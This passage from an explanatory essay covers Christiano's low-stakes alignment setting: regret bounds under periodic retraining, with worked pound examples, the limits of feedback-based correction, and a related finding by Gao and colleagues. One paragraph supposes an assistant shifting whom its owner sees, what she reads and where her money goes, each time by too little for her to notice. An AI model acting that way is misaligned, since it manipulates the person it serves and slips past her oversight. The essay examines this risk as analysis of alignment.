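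In such a setting, Christiano aims to keep the total loss from growing faster than ρk√T. The loss is measured against a system that always acts as people want. Here ρ is the most that one decision can lose, k is the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. Suppose an assistant's worst mistake costs £5 and retraining takes effect after ten decisions. Leaving out a constant factor, it would lose £5,000 over 10,000 decisions, or 50 pence per decision. Over a million decisions, it would lose £50,000, or 5 pence per decision, so its accuracy on the first day matters much less than how quickly it improves.

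Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind only for simpler learning problems than training a neural network, though Christiano thinks it reasonable to expect something similar there. He also assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision was, which he admits nobody has. If the owner's complaints are the only measure, retraining will fix the mistakes she notices, but not those she misses or has come to like.

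Gao and colleagues similarly conclude that, under their simplifying assumptions, repeatedly collecting fresh human feedback during training would reduce the loss from extreme answers but not the loss from ordinary random error.

A reader who later commented on Christiano's post thinks existing techniques are good enough to declare the low-stakes problem solved. That may be true of lunch orders and playlists, where the assistant's owner soon finds out whether she likes the result. But Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. For example, an assistant could change whom its owner sees, what she reads and where her money goes, each time by too little for her to notice.

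For the father in a coma, his daughter and the AI system each get one prediction and no feedback. Their accuracy on a single question therefore matters far more for him than for someone who can correct an assistant that orders lunch every day.
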